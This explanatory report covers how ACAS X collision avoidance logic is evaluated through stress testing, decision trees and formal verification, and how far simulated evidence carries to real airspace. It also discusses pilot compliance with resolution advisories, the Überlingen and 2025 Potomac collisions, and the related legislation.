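When Lee and colleagues discussed the result with the ACAS X developers, they learned that it was a known problem with pairwise coordination, which the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on. The search had still found a genuine design problem without access to the coordination code, which is good evidence that the method works. The simulation showed three identical instructions, but explaining them took the developers' knowledge of the design and its messages.

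A tree trained on two-aircraft encounters could not find this problem. With logs of three-aircraft encounters, a short rule could test whether all three aircraft have a multithreat RA in the same second. The learner would also need the coordination messages as attributes to find the circle of agreements behind the problem.

Other three-aircraft NMACs call for a different decision. In one, an aircraft has traffic below it and more descending from above, and Lee and colleagues are not sure that any satisfactory way out exists. ACAS X computes the worst expected result of each possible action against any single intruder, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Katz and colleagues show that this method can select no manoeuvre when threats on opposite sides are equally close.

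### Near misses under one system only

A replacement for TCAS should not fail where TCAS succeeds. *Differential adaptive stress testing* searches for such cases by running two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and the other with TCAS. The total reward for a pair of runs has three parts:

- **ACAS X run:** a bonus R if it ends in an NMAC, otherwise minus its miss distance.
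- **TCAS run:** minus R if it ends in an NMAC, otherwise plus its miss distance.
- **Likelihood:** the log likelihoods of both runs, added together.

The numbers below are invented, with R set to 5,000 and distances in feet.

| Outcome | ACAS X part | TCAS part | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X fails; TCAS misses by 800 ft | +5,000 | +800 | −300 | **5,500** |
| Neither fails; misses of 600 and 800 ft | −600 | +800 | −200 | 0 |
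| Both fail | +5,000 | −5,000 | −250 | −250 |
| Only TCAS fails; ACAS X misses by 700 ft | −700 | −5,000 | −250 | −5,950 |

This reward still counts the TCAS miss distance after the search has found a qualifying case, so a case in which the aircraft miss each other by 2,000 feet under TCAS can score higher than a much more likely one in which they miss by 800 feet. The top result is therefore not always the most likely failure, whereas it would be in ordinary stress testing with a large enough bonus.

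Another complication is that the two simulators share random seeds but not pilot commands, so once the RAs differ, part of the difference in outcome may come from the pilots. An analyst can check this by taking the intended commands from the ACAS X run and replaying them with TCAS on board.

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 two-aircraft starting conditions and kept the ten best paths from each. They then swapped the two systems and repeated the search.

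| | NMAC with ACAS Xa 0.10.3 only | NMAC with TCAS 7.1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starts that produced them | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the result agrees with Monte Carlo studies that favour ACAS X. Comparing the number of starts is better than comparing the number of paths, because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. If both systems were equally easy to break, and all 32 starts were different, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about one time in 20. The search supports the conclusion that ACAS X is safer, but the Monte Carlo comparisons are much stronger evidence.

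### Late alerts and high vertical rates

The search was more useful for showing where ACAS X is weaker. In one example, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second (4,200 feet per minute), and ACAS X tells both to level off. At 70 feet per second, each aircraft covers 350 feet during the five-second delay and about 300 more while it levels off at a quarter of *g*, so the two need about 1,300 feet of vertical separation to level off before they reach the same altitude.

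The aircraft cross in altitude before the instructions take effect. ACAS X then strengthens the RA in its original direction, which brings them back together, and the NMAC occurs at second 40. In the same encounter, TCAS issues no RA and the aircraft miss each other, so ACAS X appears to have induced this NMAC. The encounter also resembles category 6, in which ACAS X keeps to a direction after the aircraft have swapped altitudes. But the vertical rates are much higher here, so the tree's first test would send this encounter to a different branch.

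In another example, one aircraft turns while it climbs at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS prevents the NMAC by alerting both aircraft earlier than ACAS X does.

Lee and colleagues connect these failures to ACAS X's deliberately late alerts, which can be harmful when vertical rates are high. Alerting late avoids many unnecessary alerts. Holland and colleagues show that when two level aircraft approach head-on, TCAS starts alerting about 26 seconds before they pass, even if they are 500 feet apart in altitude, while ACAS X issues no alert at that separation. Just over half of recorded US TCAS alerts came from aircraft flying with this normal visual separation, and the 2013 version of ACAS X alerted 67% less often than TCAS in such encounters.

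If the designers made every alert earlier, many of these unnecessary alerts would come back. A narrower fix might apply only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically, since the table already includes both vertical rates. The designers would still have to put this fix through the full evaluation. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 ACAS X failures operationally rare, which is a reason to accept them if a fix noticeably worsens performance elsewhere.

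### Labels for a tree that compares systems

A tree could describe the situations in which ACAS X does worse than TCAS. Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes: both systems fail, neither fails, only ACAS X fails, or only TCAS fails. A tree that separates "only ACAS X" from "only TCAS" would describe where each system is weaker than the other. One that separates "only ACAS X" from "both fail" would describe the ACAS X failures that TCAS could have avoided.

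The records should end at the first second when the two systems' outputs differ. Both runs are identical until then, but later data would include the consequences of the difference, and the tree might only learn that the outcomes differ because the aircraft were in different places. The first RA from each system could be an extra attribute.

The existing search doesn't provide enough data for this, because its 28 ACAS X failures come from only ten starts. At the same success rate, 200 productive starts would take 54,000 starts in all, or 324 million simulated encounters with 3,000 iterations per start and two simulators. The Lincoln Laboratory comparison on its US traffic model is a more promising source. Its NMAC rates imply about 1,040 NMACs with ACAS Xa and 1,300 with TCAS, from six million encounters. If the laboratory ran both systems on the same encounters and kept the logs, software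 could label the encounters without another search, and the proportions would match the traffic model.

### What the proofs cover

*Formal verification* can show that a failure is impossible within a mathematical model, which stress testing can't do. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied it to the table of an Xa prototype, working closely with the ACAS X developers.

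They began by defining a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of situations in which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid an NMAC. For a climb, the intruder is in the safe region if, at every later time t,

|r − vt| > 500 feet, or h < H(t) − 100 feet.

r is the horizontal distance to the intruder, v is the closing speed, and h is the intruder's initial height above the ownship. H(t) is how far the ownship has risen relative to the intruder by time t if the pilot does the minimum the advisory requires. A pilot who climbs harder only gains more room. This version assumes the pilot responds immediately, and others allow for a delay.

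Jeannin and colleagues then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that if the aircraft start in a safe region, and every new advisory is also safe when it is issued, no NMAC can occur. The last step was to compare the safe regions with the advice at 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a three-second pilot delay:

- At 97.7% of the points, the advice was safe or no available advisory would have been.
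- At 2.3%, about 15 billion points, another advisory would have been safe but the table recommended something else.

The 97.7% is not a safety rate, because it includes situations that no advisory could resolve and weights every point equally, regardless of how often, if ever, aircraft reach it. A counterexample doesn't always mean an NMAC, because the analysis assumes that ACAS X never corrects its advice, and in many of these cases it would.

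The guarantee also assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant speed and vertical rate and has no collision avoidance system. The comparison covered only the table's grid points and left out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight. It also excluded an advisory for encounters with several aircraft, so it couldn't have revealed the three-aircraft problem.

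Even so, one counterexample led to a documented improvement. In it, an intruder is 4,000 feet ahead of the ownship and 1,200 feet above it, closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the ownship climbs at the same rate. If neither pilot changes anything, the aircraft cross in altitude after 12 seconds and are more than 700 feet apart vertically by the time they are close horizontally. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", so the ownship levels off while the intruder keeps descending, and they meet about 20 seconds later.

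After inspecting the table, the team found that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause of the bad advice. Jeannin and colleagues report that developers were improving the estimates in response. The tree study does not connect a specific case to a cause inside the system and then to a change in this way. The connection was easier to establish here because a counterexample identifies the exact table entry that gave the bad advice, whereas an NMAC category describes the result of a whole encounter.

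A tree could still help with this work. Jeannin and colleagues wanted to categorize their 15 billion counterexamples, which are too many for people to read. Each counterexample is a single situation described by a few numbers, so an ordinary decision tree might be enough.

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou used a different model. They studied probabilistic methods, which can examine every state and path of a model and suit ACAS X because its underlying model is probabilistic. They also noted shortcomings in ready-made tools. Lee and colleagues cite this work as an example of formal analysis that had to simplify the system or cover only part of it.

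*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption of a passive intruder and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the earlier safety theorem as a test case for carrying a proof over to a reformulated model. The ACAS X proof and the table check used different but equivalent definitions of the safe region, and the safety result transfers easily between them.

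### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each method supports a different kind of statement.

| Method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | An NMAC rate for the modelled traffic and pilots | An explanation of the NMACs |
| Adaptive stress testing | The existence of particular failures | Their frequency, or the absence of others |
| Differential stress testing | Cases where one system does worse | An overall ranking of the systems |
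| Decision tree | Hypotheses about groups of failures | Causes, or a complete list of failures |
| Formal verification | The absence of NMACs under stated assumptions | Safety when the assumptions fail |

The methods work best together. For example, once replays and a direct sample have justified a fix, a proof may show that it works for every situation in a simplified model, which no number of simulations can do.

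### One claim in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A decision tree can contribute to a safety case if the argument relies on the tree only for what it can show.

Take category 5, in which the aircraft cross in altitude without an RA and then turn back towards each other. The developers might make this claim: "In modelled two-aircraft encounters, fewer than 1 in 100,000 end in an NMAC because the aircraft turned back after crossing without an RA." The evidence could look like this, with invented figures:

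- **Frequency.** In six million new encounters from the traffic model, software finds 40 NMACs of this kind. That is 6.7 in a million, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.1, so the claim holds.
- **Cost of a fix.** With an RA at every such crossing, 25 of the 40 NMACs disappear, but 30,000 more encounters trigger an alert. Each NMAC avoided costs 1,200 extra alerts.
- **Origin.** A category in the decision tree led the team to look for this group.

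The tree is supporting evidence here. The team examined these encounters because of it, but they found the frequency by searching directly for the events in the claim. The count of 40 would still be valid if the category turned out to be a chance result of one dataset.

A reviewer should raise several doubts:

- **Does the search match the claim?** None of the tests for category 5 involves altitude, so the team can't simply reuse its rule. It has to write a new one that detects the crossing and the turn back.
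- **Is the sample new?** If the team adjusted the rule after seeing these six million encounters, the interval is too narrow.
- **Is the logic the same?** The published tree describes prototype 0.9.8, and later changes may have added or removed groups.
- **Which NMACs are missing?** On unseen encounters, the best trees missed about 16% of NMACs. Nobody should present the six categories as a complete list of the ways ACAS X can fail.
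- **How realistic are the pilots and sensors?** Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, argue that existing validation methods reflect noise and variation between pilots "to a limited extent only". A fixed five-second delay is a clear example.

The last doubt could change the result in either direction. Pilots who react more slowly would make some NMACs worse, while pilots who react to a traffic advisory might never turn back.

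### From the standard to the aircraft

ACAS X reaches an aircraft through several approvals, which Katz and colleagues set out:

1. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, agree on a performance standard. For Xa this is RTCA DO-385A. It covers the system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests, and it includes the logic itself as code in the Julia language.
2. Aviation authorities tell manufacturers how to build equipment that meets the standard. The FAA does so in a *technical standard order*, TSO-C219 for Xa and Xo, and Europe has an equivalent.
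3. A manufacturer shows that the equipment works properly on a particular type of aircraft, and receives a type certificate or a supplement to one.
4. Authorities also set procedures and training for pilots and controllers.

Explanations of NMACs are most useful in step 1. While the standard is being developed, the design team regularly reports safety and alerting results to the RTCA and EUROCAE committees, and other organisations often run their own evaluations. Categorising the remaining NMACs could help a committee decide whether they are acceptable. After the standard is published, all manufacturers work from the same logic, so a flaw in it would affect every product and should be corrected in the standard.

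The process that Katz and colleagues describe focuses on measured performance, tests, installation and procedures. None of its steps requires developers to explain groups of failures. On this account, a tree would be a voluntary addition, but anyone planning to submit one as evidence should check the detailed wording of DO-385A and TSO-C219.

Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks and other complex systems will require new regulatory processes. Whether rules on explainability for machine learning would cover the trees depends on what the software does. A tree that runs on the ground to help engineers read simulation logs doesn't advise pilots, so a requirement for on-board systems to explain their outputs wouldn't normally apply to it. The ACAS Xa table isn't a trained network either.

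Explainability rules could become relevant if ACAS X changed in one of two ways. The first would be to replace its tables with the neural networks that researchers have used to compress them. A regulator might then want explanations of a network's advisories, which a tree of NMAC categories wouldn't provide because it describes encounters rather than individual choices of advisory. The second would be to rely on the tree for assurance, for example by letting engineers skip encounters it labels "no NMAC". The tree's errors could then hide a failure, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for evidence that the tree is reliable.

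## How far simulated evidence reaches into real airspace

A simulated NMAC rate can be wrong because the sample is too small (*sampling error*) or because the simulator differs from real flight (*model error*). Simulating more encounters reduces only the sampling error.

### How precise the simulated rates are

In the SAVAL set of 75,173,906 encounters, ACAS Xa 0.10.3 had an NMAC probability of 3.627 × 10⁻⁴. If every encounter counts equally, that is about 27,266 NMACs. The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is roughly its square root, here 165, so the relative standard error is

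165 / 27,266 ≈ 0.6%.

A 95% interval for the NMAC probability runs from about 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.67 × 10⁻⁴.

The error is larger if the encounters have unequal weights. If 100 heavily weighted NMACs make up half of the estimated probability, their share has a relative error of 10%, which gives the total an error of about 5%.

Even 5% is small compared with the effect of choosing different encounters. The same prototype's NMAC rate on LLCEM is less than half its rate on SAVAL, and its advantage over TCAS is 17% on SAVAL and 54% on SA01. Gaps of that size come from the encounters, not sampling error, so anyone who applies one of these figures to real traffic has to argue that the encounter set behind it resembles real traffic.

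European validators have used an even larger sample. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 on encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, supplied the model that generated these encounters. A sample that large gives very precise estimates for the modelled traffic, but it contains nothing that the model leaves out.

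When a test produces no failures at all, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

To show with 95% confidence that the NMAC probability is below the LLCEM rate of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, a tester would need about 17,200 encounters without an NMAC. At one encounter per 48 flight hours, that would take roughly 826,000 hours of flying.

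The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, that the tester would notice every failure, and that the trials are drawn from the traffic the claim covers. Three million simulated encounters without an NMAC would support an upper bound of one NMAC per million encounters in the simulator. Extending that bound to real airspace requires separate evidence that the simulator is realistic.

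### Simplifications that could mislead

The simulator used for the stress tests gives ACAS X noise-free measurements, which probably makes the system look better than it is. ACAS X averages its costs over a belief because the intruder's exact position is uncertain, and perfect measurements remove much of that uncertainty. Real measurements can be coarse. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the altimeter on the Army helicopter in the 2025 accident sent its altitude to the transponder in steps of 100 feet, the entire vertical limit in the definition of an NMAC. When two aircraft are nearly level, an error of that size can change which one appears higher, and therefore which one should climb. Measurement error won't always be harmful, because uncertainty can also lead ACAS X to alert earlier.

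The simulator ignores traffic advisories (TAs), which probably has the opposite effect. A pilot who has seen the other aircraft is less likely to climb into it, so some simulated near misses might never happen in flight. The NTSB cites Australian research in which alerts made a pilot's visual search about eight times as effective. But a pilot who sees the traffic may also decide that the RA is unnecessary. Other pilots behave as the simulator assumes. PSA Airlines, which operated the regional jet in the 2025 accident, tells its crews to look for the traffic after a TA but not to manoeuvre on that alone.

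Unrealistic starting positions can make ACAS X look worse than it is. If a search starts two aircraft in a position that controllers and pilots would never allow, the resulting near miss is weak evidence of the risk to passengers, but a tree may still give it a category. The encounter model can also omit situations that do occur. LLCEM, for example, leaves out parallel approaches and pairs of aircraft flying under visual rules. A national model also averages out the peculiarities of individual airports.

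Simulating perfect sensors may undercount one kind of failure, while leaving out traffic advisories may overcount another. The total could then look plausible even though the mix of categories is wrong.

### What pilots do when an RA comes

Simulated pilots obey almost every RA after a fixed delay. Real pilots are much less consistent.

The largest study, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours over core European airspace in one year. Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL used radar data to judge how pilots responded to TCAS RAs. They classified only 38% of the RAs as followed. In 58%, the pilots did not follow the RA or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, gives the share of opposite manoeuvres as 34%.

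The 38% appears to describe the response eight seconds after the RA, when a simulated pilot starting from level flight would only just have reached 1,500 feet per minute. Drozdowski and Michalski report a marked improvement at 12 seconds, although pilots still failed to fly almost a third of RAs correctly. Some of the opposite manoeuvres may be climbs or descents that the pilot had not yet reversed.

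A late response is still dangerous because, at 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot who starts four seconds later than the simulated one climbs or descends 100 feet less.

Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably than radar data suggest. In a survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of resolution advisories (RAs) and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. Their main reason for not following an RA, given in 45% of cases, was that they had the traffic in sight. Pilots may forget or leave out their mistakes in a survey, but their answers can explain manoeuvres that radar only records.

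An earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The second figure casts particular doubt on the simulator's rule that pilots respond to later RAs as reliably as to the first, and faster.

*The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to issue only TAs, so their crews get no RAs. In the stress tests, by contrast, both aircraft always carry a working ACAS X.

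A rough calculation shows how much compliance matters. Suppose that when pilots follow every RA, the risk ratio is 0.125 with TCAS and 0.100 with ACAS Xa, which is 20% lower, and that an RA has no effect if the pilot doesn't follow it. If a share c of pilots comply, the overall risk ratio is c × r + (1 − c), where r is the ratio with full compliance.

| RAs followed | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS Xa | Advantage of ACAS Xa |
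|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.300 | 0.280 | 7% |
| 38% | 0.668 | 0.658 | 1% |

In this example, raising compliance from 80% to 100% with TCAS reduces the risk ratio by 0.175. Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa at 80% compliance reduces it by only 0.020.

The calculation is too simple to serve as a forecast. A late response still gives some separation, and a manoeuvre in the wrong direction can be worse than no response. Pilots may also be more likely to comply in the rare encounters that are dangerous. ACAS Xa could improve compliance too, since it alerts less often and pilots may take the remaining alerts more seriously. That could be one of its main benefits, but a simulation in which every pilot complies can't measure it.

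Imperfect pilots aren't difficult to simulate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested TCAS version 7.1 on 500,000 encounters with various combinations of equipment and pilot response. The ACAS X stress tests could similarly draw each pilot's delay and compliance from measured data. A tree trained on the results would probably produce new categories, and some of the existing six might shrink.

### What flight tests and monitoring added

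The flight evidence for ACAS X includes 279 scripted encounters and a nine-month operational evaluation. Even if none of the 279 encounters had ended in an NMAC, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the NMAC rate of 3 / 279, or 1.1%, about 60 times the simulated rate on LLCEM. The bound also wouldn't apply to real traffic, because scripted encounters aren't a sample of it.

Flight tests are more useful for checking the parts that a simulator replaces with assumptions. After the operational evaluation, developers changed the traffic-advisory logic and the tracking. The stress-test simulator was poorly suited to revealing problems in either, because its simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and its sensors had no noise.

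Monitoring can add evidence from ordinary flights, because aircraft transmit their RAs and ground receivers can record them. No airline flies ACAS Xa yet, so the available data concern TCAS, but they still show which encounters occur and how pilots respond.

The data are often incomplete. NTSB investigators obtained records of 366 RAs within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National Airport from April 2023 to March 2025. Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of them. It found a possible match for another 115 and no usable track for the remaining 128. To replay an encounter with ACAS X, a developer needs the paths of both aircraft, so only about a third of these RAs would make reliable test cases.

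### Überlingen and the reversal problem

In July 2002, a DHL cargo aircraft and a Russian-built charter aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing 71 people. TCAS had instructed the cargo crew to descend and the charter crew to climb. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the charter crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended.

The obvious correction was to reverse the RAs and tell the cargo aircraft to climb. TCAS version 7.0 could issue reversals, but its conditions for doing so worked badly when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed close in altitude. The logic paired a climb for one aircraft with a descent for the other, so its advice depended on both crews complying. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is following its RA, and can reverse the compliant crew's instruction if the other crew is not complying.

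Engineers call this weakness SA01, and the encounter set where ACAS Xa had its largest advantage over TCAS is probably named after it. If so, the 54% reduction describes performance on a known difficult problem rather than in typical traffic.

The stress-test simulator can't produce a collision like the one at Überlingen, because its pilots always comply after the response delay. The probability that a crew keeps descending against an instruction to climb is zero, so the search can't find the resulting collision, and a tree trained on the output has no examples of it.

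PSA's manual now instructs pilots to follow an RA even if it contradicts air traffic control. The European radar data suggest that written procedures don't guarantee the right response, which is a good reason to keep non-compliant pilots in the simulations.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 was descending towards runway 33 at Reagan National when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. The jet carried TCAS, and the helicopter's transponder was replying to its signals. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but never received an RA.

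TCAS suppresses all RAs below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was already under that limit. Caleb Wagner, who led the investigation's airplane systems group, told the NTSB's board that TCAS had worked as designed (Wagner, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026).

TCAS stops issuing RAs below certain *inhibit altitudes* to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers developed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could set off RAs in aircraft that were landing. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which reduces that problem, but the inhibit altitudes have not changed. Only one of the five PSA pilots the NTSB asked knew the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing RAs.

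The TA was of little help to the crew because it didn't include the helicopter's position. They would have had to check a display before looking outside, while turning toward a short runway at night. The NTSB considers it unlikely that they managed a focused search.

A helicopter flying along the eastern shoreline at the maximum published altitude of 200 feet had about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet approaching runway 33, less than the 100-foot limit for an NMAC. So two crews could follow their expected paths and still come within that limit if they arrived at the same time.

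RA statistics did not make the airport look unusually dangerous. It had 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights from February 2020 to February 2025, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But TCAS can't issue RAs close to the ground, so this count omits the low encounters that mattered here. Counting only RAs missed a lot of close traffic. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the airport triggered 5,328 TAs on airliners but only 78 RAs. The low-altitude inhibit doesn't explain the whole difference, because TAs normally outnumber RAs.

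### Replaying the accident with other equipment

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the NTSB with different collision avoidance systems. It used either radar data, updated every 4.7 seconds, or the investigators' best second-by-second reconstruction of both flight paths. For each set-up, the laboratory ran at least 100 simulations with different surveillance errors and estimated the probability of an NMAC. The simulated pilots ignored TAs and followed every RA after the usual delay of five or three seconds.

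| Set-up | Result compared with standard TCAS |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with current inhibit altitudes | TA 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| Developmental ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

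The comparison separates the effect of the inhibit from that of the logic. ACAS Xa has the same inhibit altitudes as TCAS, so installing it with those altitudes unchanged would have given the crew more warning but no instruction. Allowing TCAS to issue RAs down to 300 feet removes most of the risk. If the remaining risk is close to 35% of the original with TCAS and 10% with ACAS Xa, switching to ACAS Xa removes about 70% of what is left.

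The ACAS Xr result is lower partly because the draft design stops issuing alerts below 200 feet. Lincoln Laboratory expects a significantly larger benefit if that limit drops to 100 feet.

These are strong results about one encounter. The laboratory replayed it with the same geometry but different equipment, as is needed to test whether a suspected cause matters. The results support the conclusion that the inhibit removed a good chance of avoiding the collision.

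The percentages are less precise than those from the large encounter sets. The report gives only the reductions, but as a hypothetical example, if standard TCAS failed in every run and a modified system failed in 9 out of 100, the 95% interval for the modified system's failure rate would be about 4% to 16%. The results also depend on a pilot responding correctly within five seconds while turning at low altitude. The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have followed an RA because of their training, but says only that doing so "may have prevented the collision".

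The NTSB cites a 20% safety improvement from general studies of ACAS Xa, which is an average over many encounters with current inhibit altitudes. The 90% figure also cannot replace this average, because it applies to one encounter and the simulation changed both the system and the altitude limit.

The replay also doesn't measure the harm that lower inhibits could do. There are 111 helicopter-related TAs a month near Reagan National alone, and if even a small share became RAs, they could interrupt many landings. A pilot who abandons a landing because of an unnecessary RA may create a new conflict with departing traffic. To judge the change, the FAA would need simulations of ordinary arrivals at many airports, including arrivals in which pilots are safely keeping other aircraft in sight.

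### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB allowed for this uncertainty by asking the FAA to require lower inhibit altitudes only if a study first shows that they are safe. It also wants traffic advisories to announce the traffic's clock position, relative altitude, distance and vertical trend.

Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B. *ADS-B Out* broadcasts an aircraft's position, and *ADS-B In* receives such broadcasts and can display or announce nearby traffic. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In gave the jet's crew alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar.

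AVweb reported that the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, initially failed in the House. The NTSB objected that the rival ALERT Act would require a study of the inhibit altitudes but leave the next step to a rulemaking committee. The ALERT Act's provisions on ACAS Xr also excluded military aircraft, so they wouldn't have covered the helicopter in this accident.

Negotiators announced a deal on the stalled legislation in mid-November 2026 (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*, 2026), but they were still discussing the military provisions (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). They reached the final agreement on 7 December. It requires ADS-B In and narrows the exception that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026).

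Congress had not passed the agreement as of 8 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). If it becomes law, the FAA will have a year to propose the equipment rule, and most aircraft the rule covers will have until the end of 2031 to comply.

ADS-B In gives pilots earlier and more detailed warnings, but it doesn't issue RAs, and requiring it wouldn't by itself change the inhibit altitudes. Operators may also have to install ACAS X, but that is less certain. In June, the trade magazine AIN (2026) wrote that they faced a mandate for "at least ADS-B In but possibly ACAS X as well".

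### Why the tree could not have named the inhibit

A decision tree can split records on a condition only if the condition is true of some records and false of others. The lowest altitude layer in the Lincoln Laboratory traffic model covers 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground. If all the training encounters took place above the inhibit altitudes, a test such as "at some point, the aircraft is descending below 900 feet" would be false for every record, so the tree could not split on it.

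If every training encounter took place below 900 feet, the test would be true for all of them. The tree might find patterns in the aircraft's paths, but it couldn't show that the missing RAs made a difference, because it would have no comparable encounters with RAs.

Including a few low-altitude encounters might not be enough. Suppose ten of the 10,000 records involve the inhibit and six of those end in an NMAC. Separating those ten records from the rest lowers the size-weighted Gini impurity from 0.1577 to 0.1572. A test that gathers 700 of the 863 NMACs into a branch of 1,000 records, as in the earlier example, lowers it about 160 times as much. Other tests would almost certainly come first, and a tree with only four levels might never test for the inhibit. A developer interested in low-altitude failures should therefore generate many of them and train a separate tree on both encounters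 with the inhibit and replays without it.

The simulator already gives ACAS X the aircraft's height above the ground, so such a test would not need a new sensor model, but it would need low-altitude traffic and a log that includes either the height or a flag for suppressed RAs. Without either attribute, the tree might show only that no RA occurred, without distinguishing suppressed RAs from cases where the logic classified the situation as safe.

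Even a successful tree would have described a rule the designers had written themselves. They needed to know how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other where the rule applied. According to the NTSB, radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 contain 15,214 events near Reagan National in which a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 96% of them during arrivals. Many may have been routine cases of pilots keeping each other in sight, and the count doesn't separate encounters below the inhibit altitude from those above it. But before the accident, developers could have used the tracks to simulate realistic low-altitude encounters with and without the inhibit.
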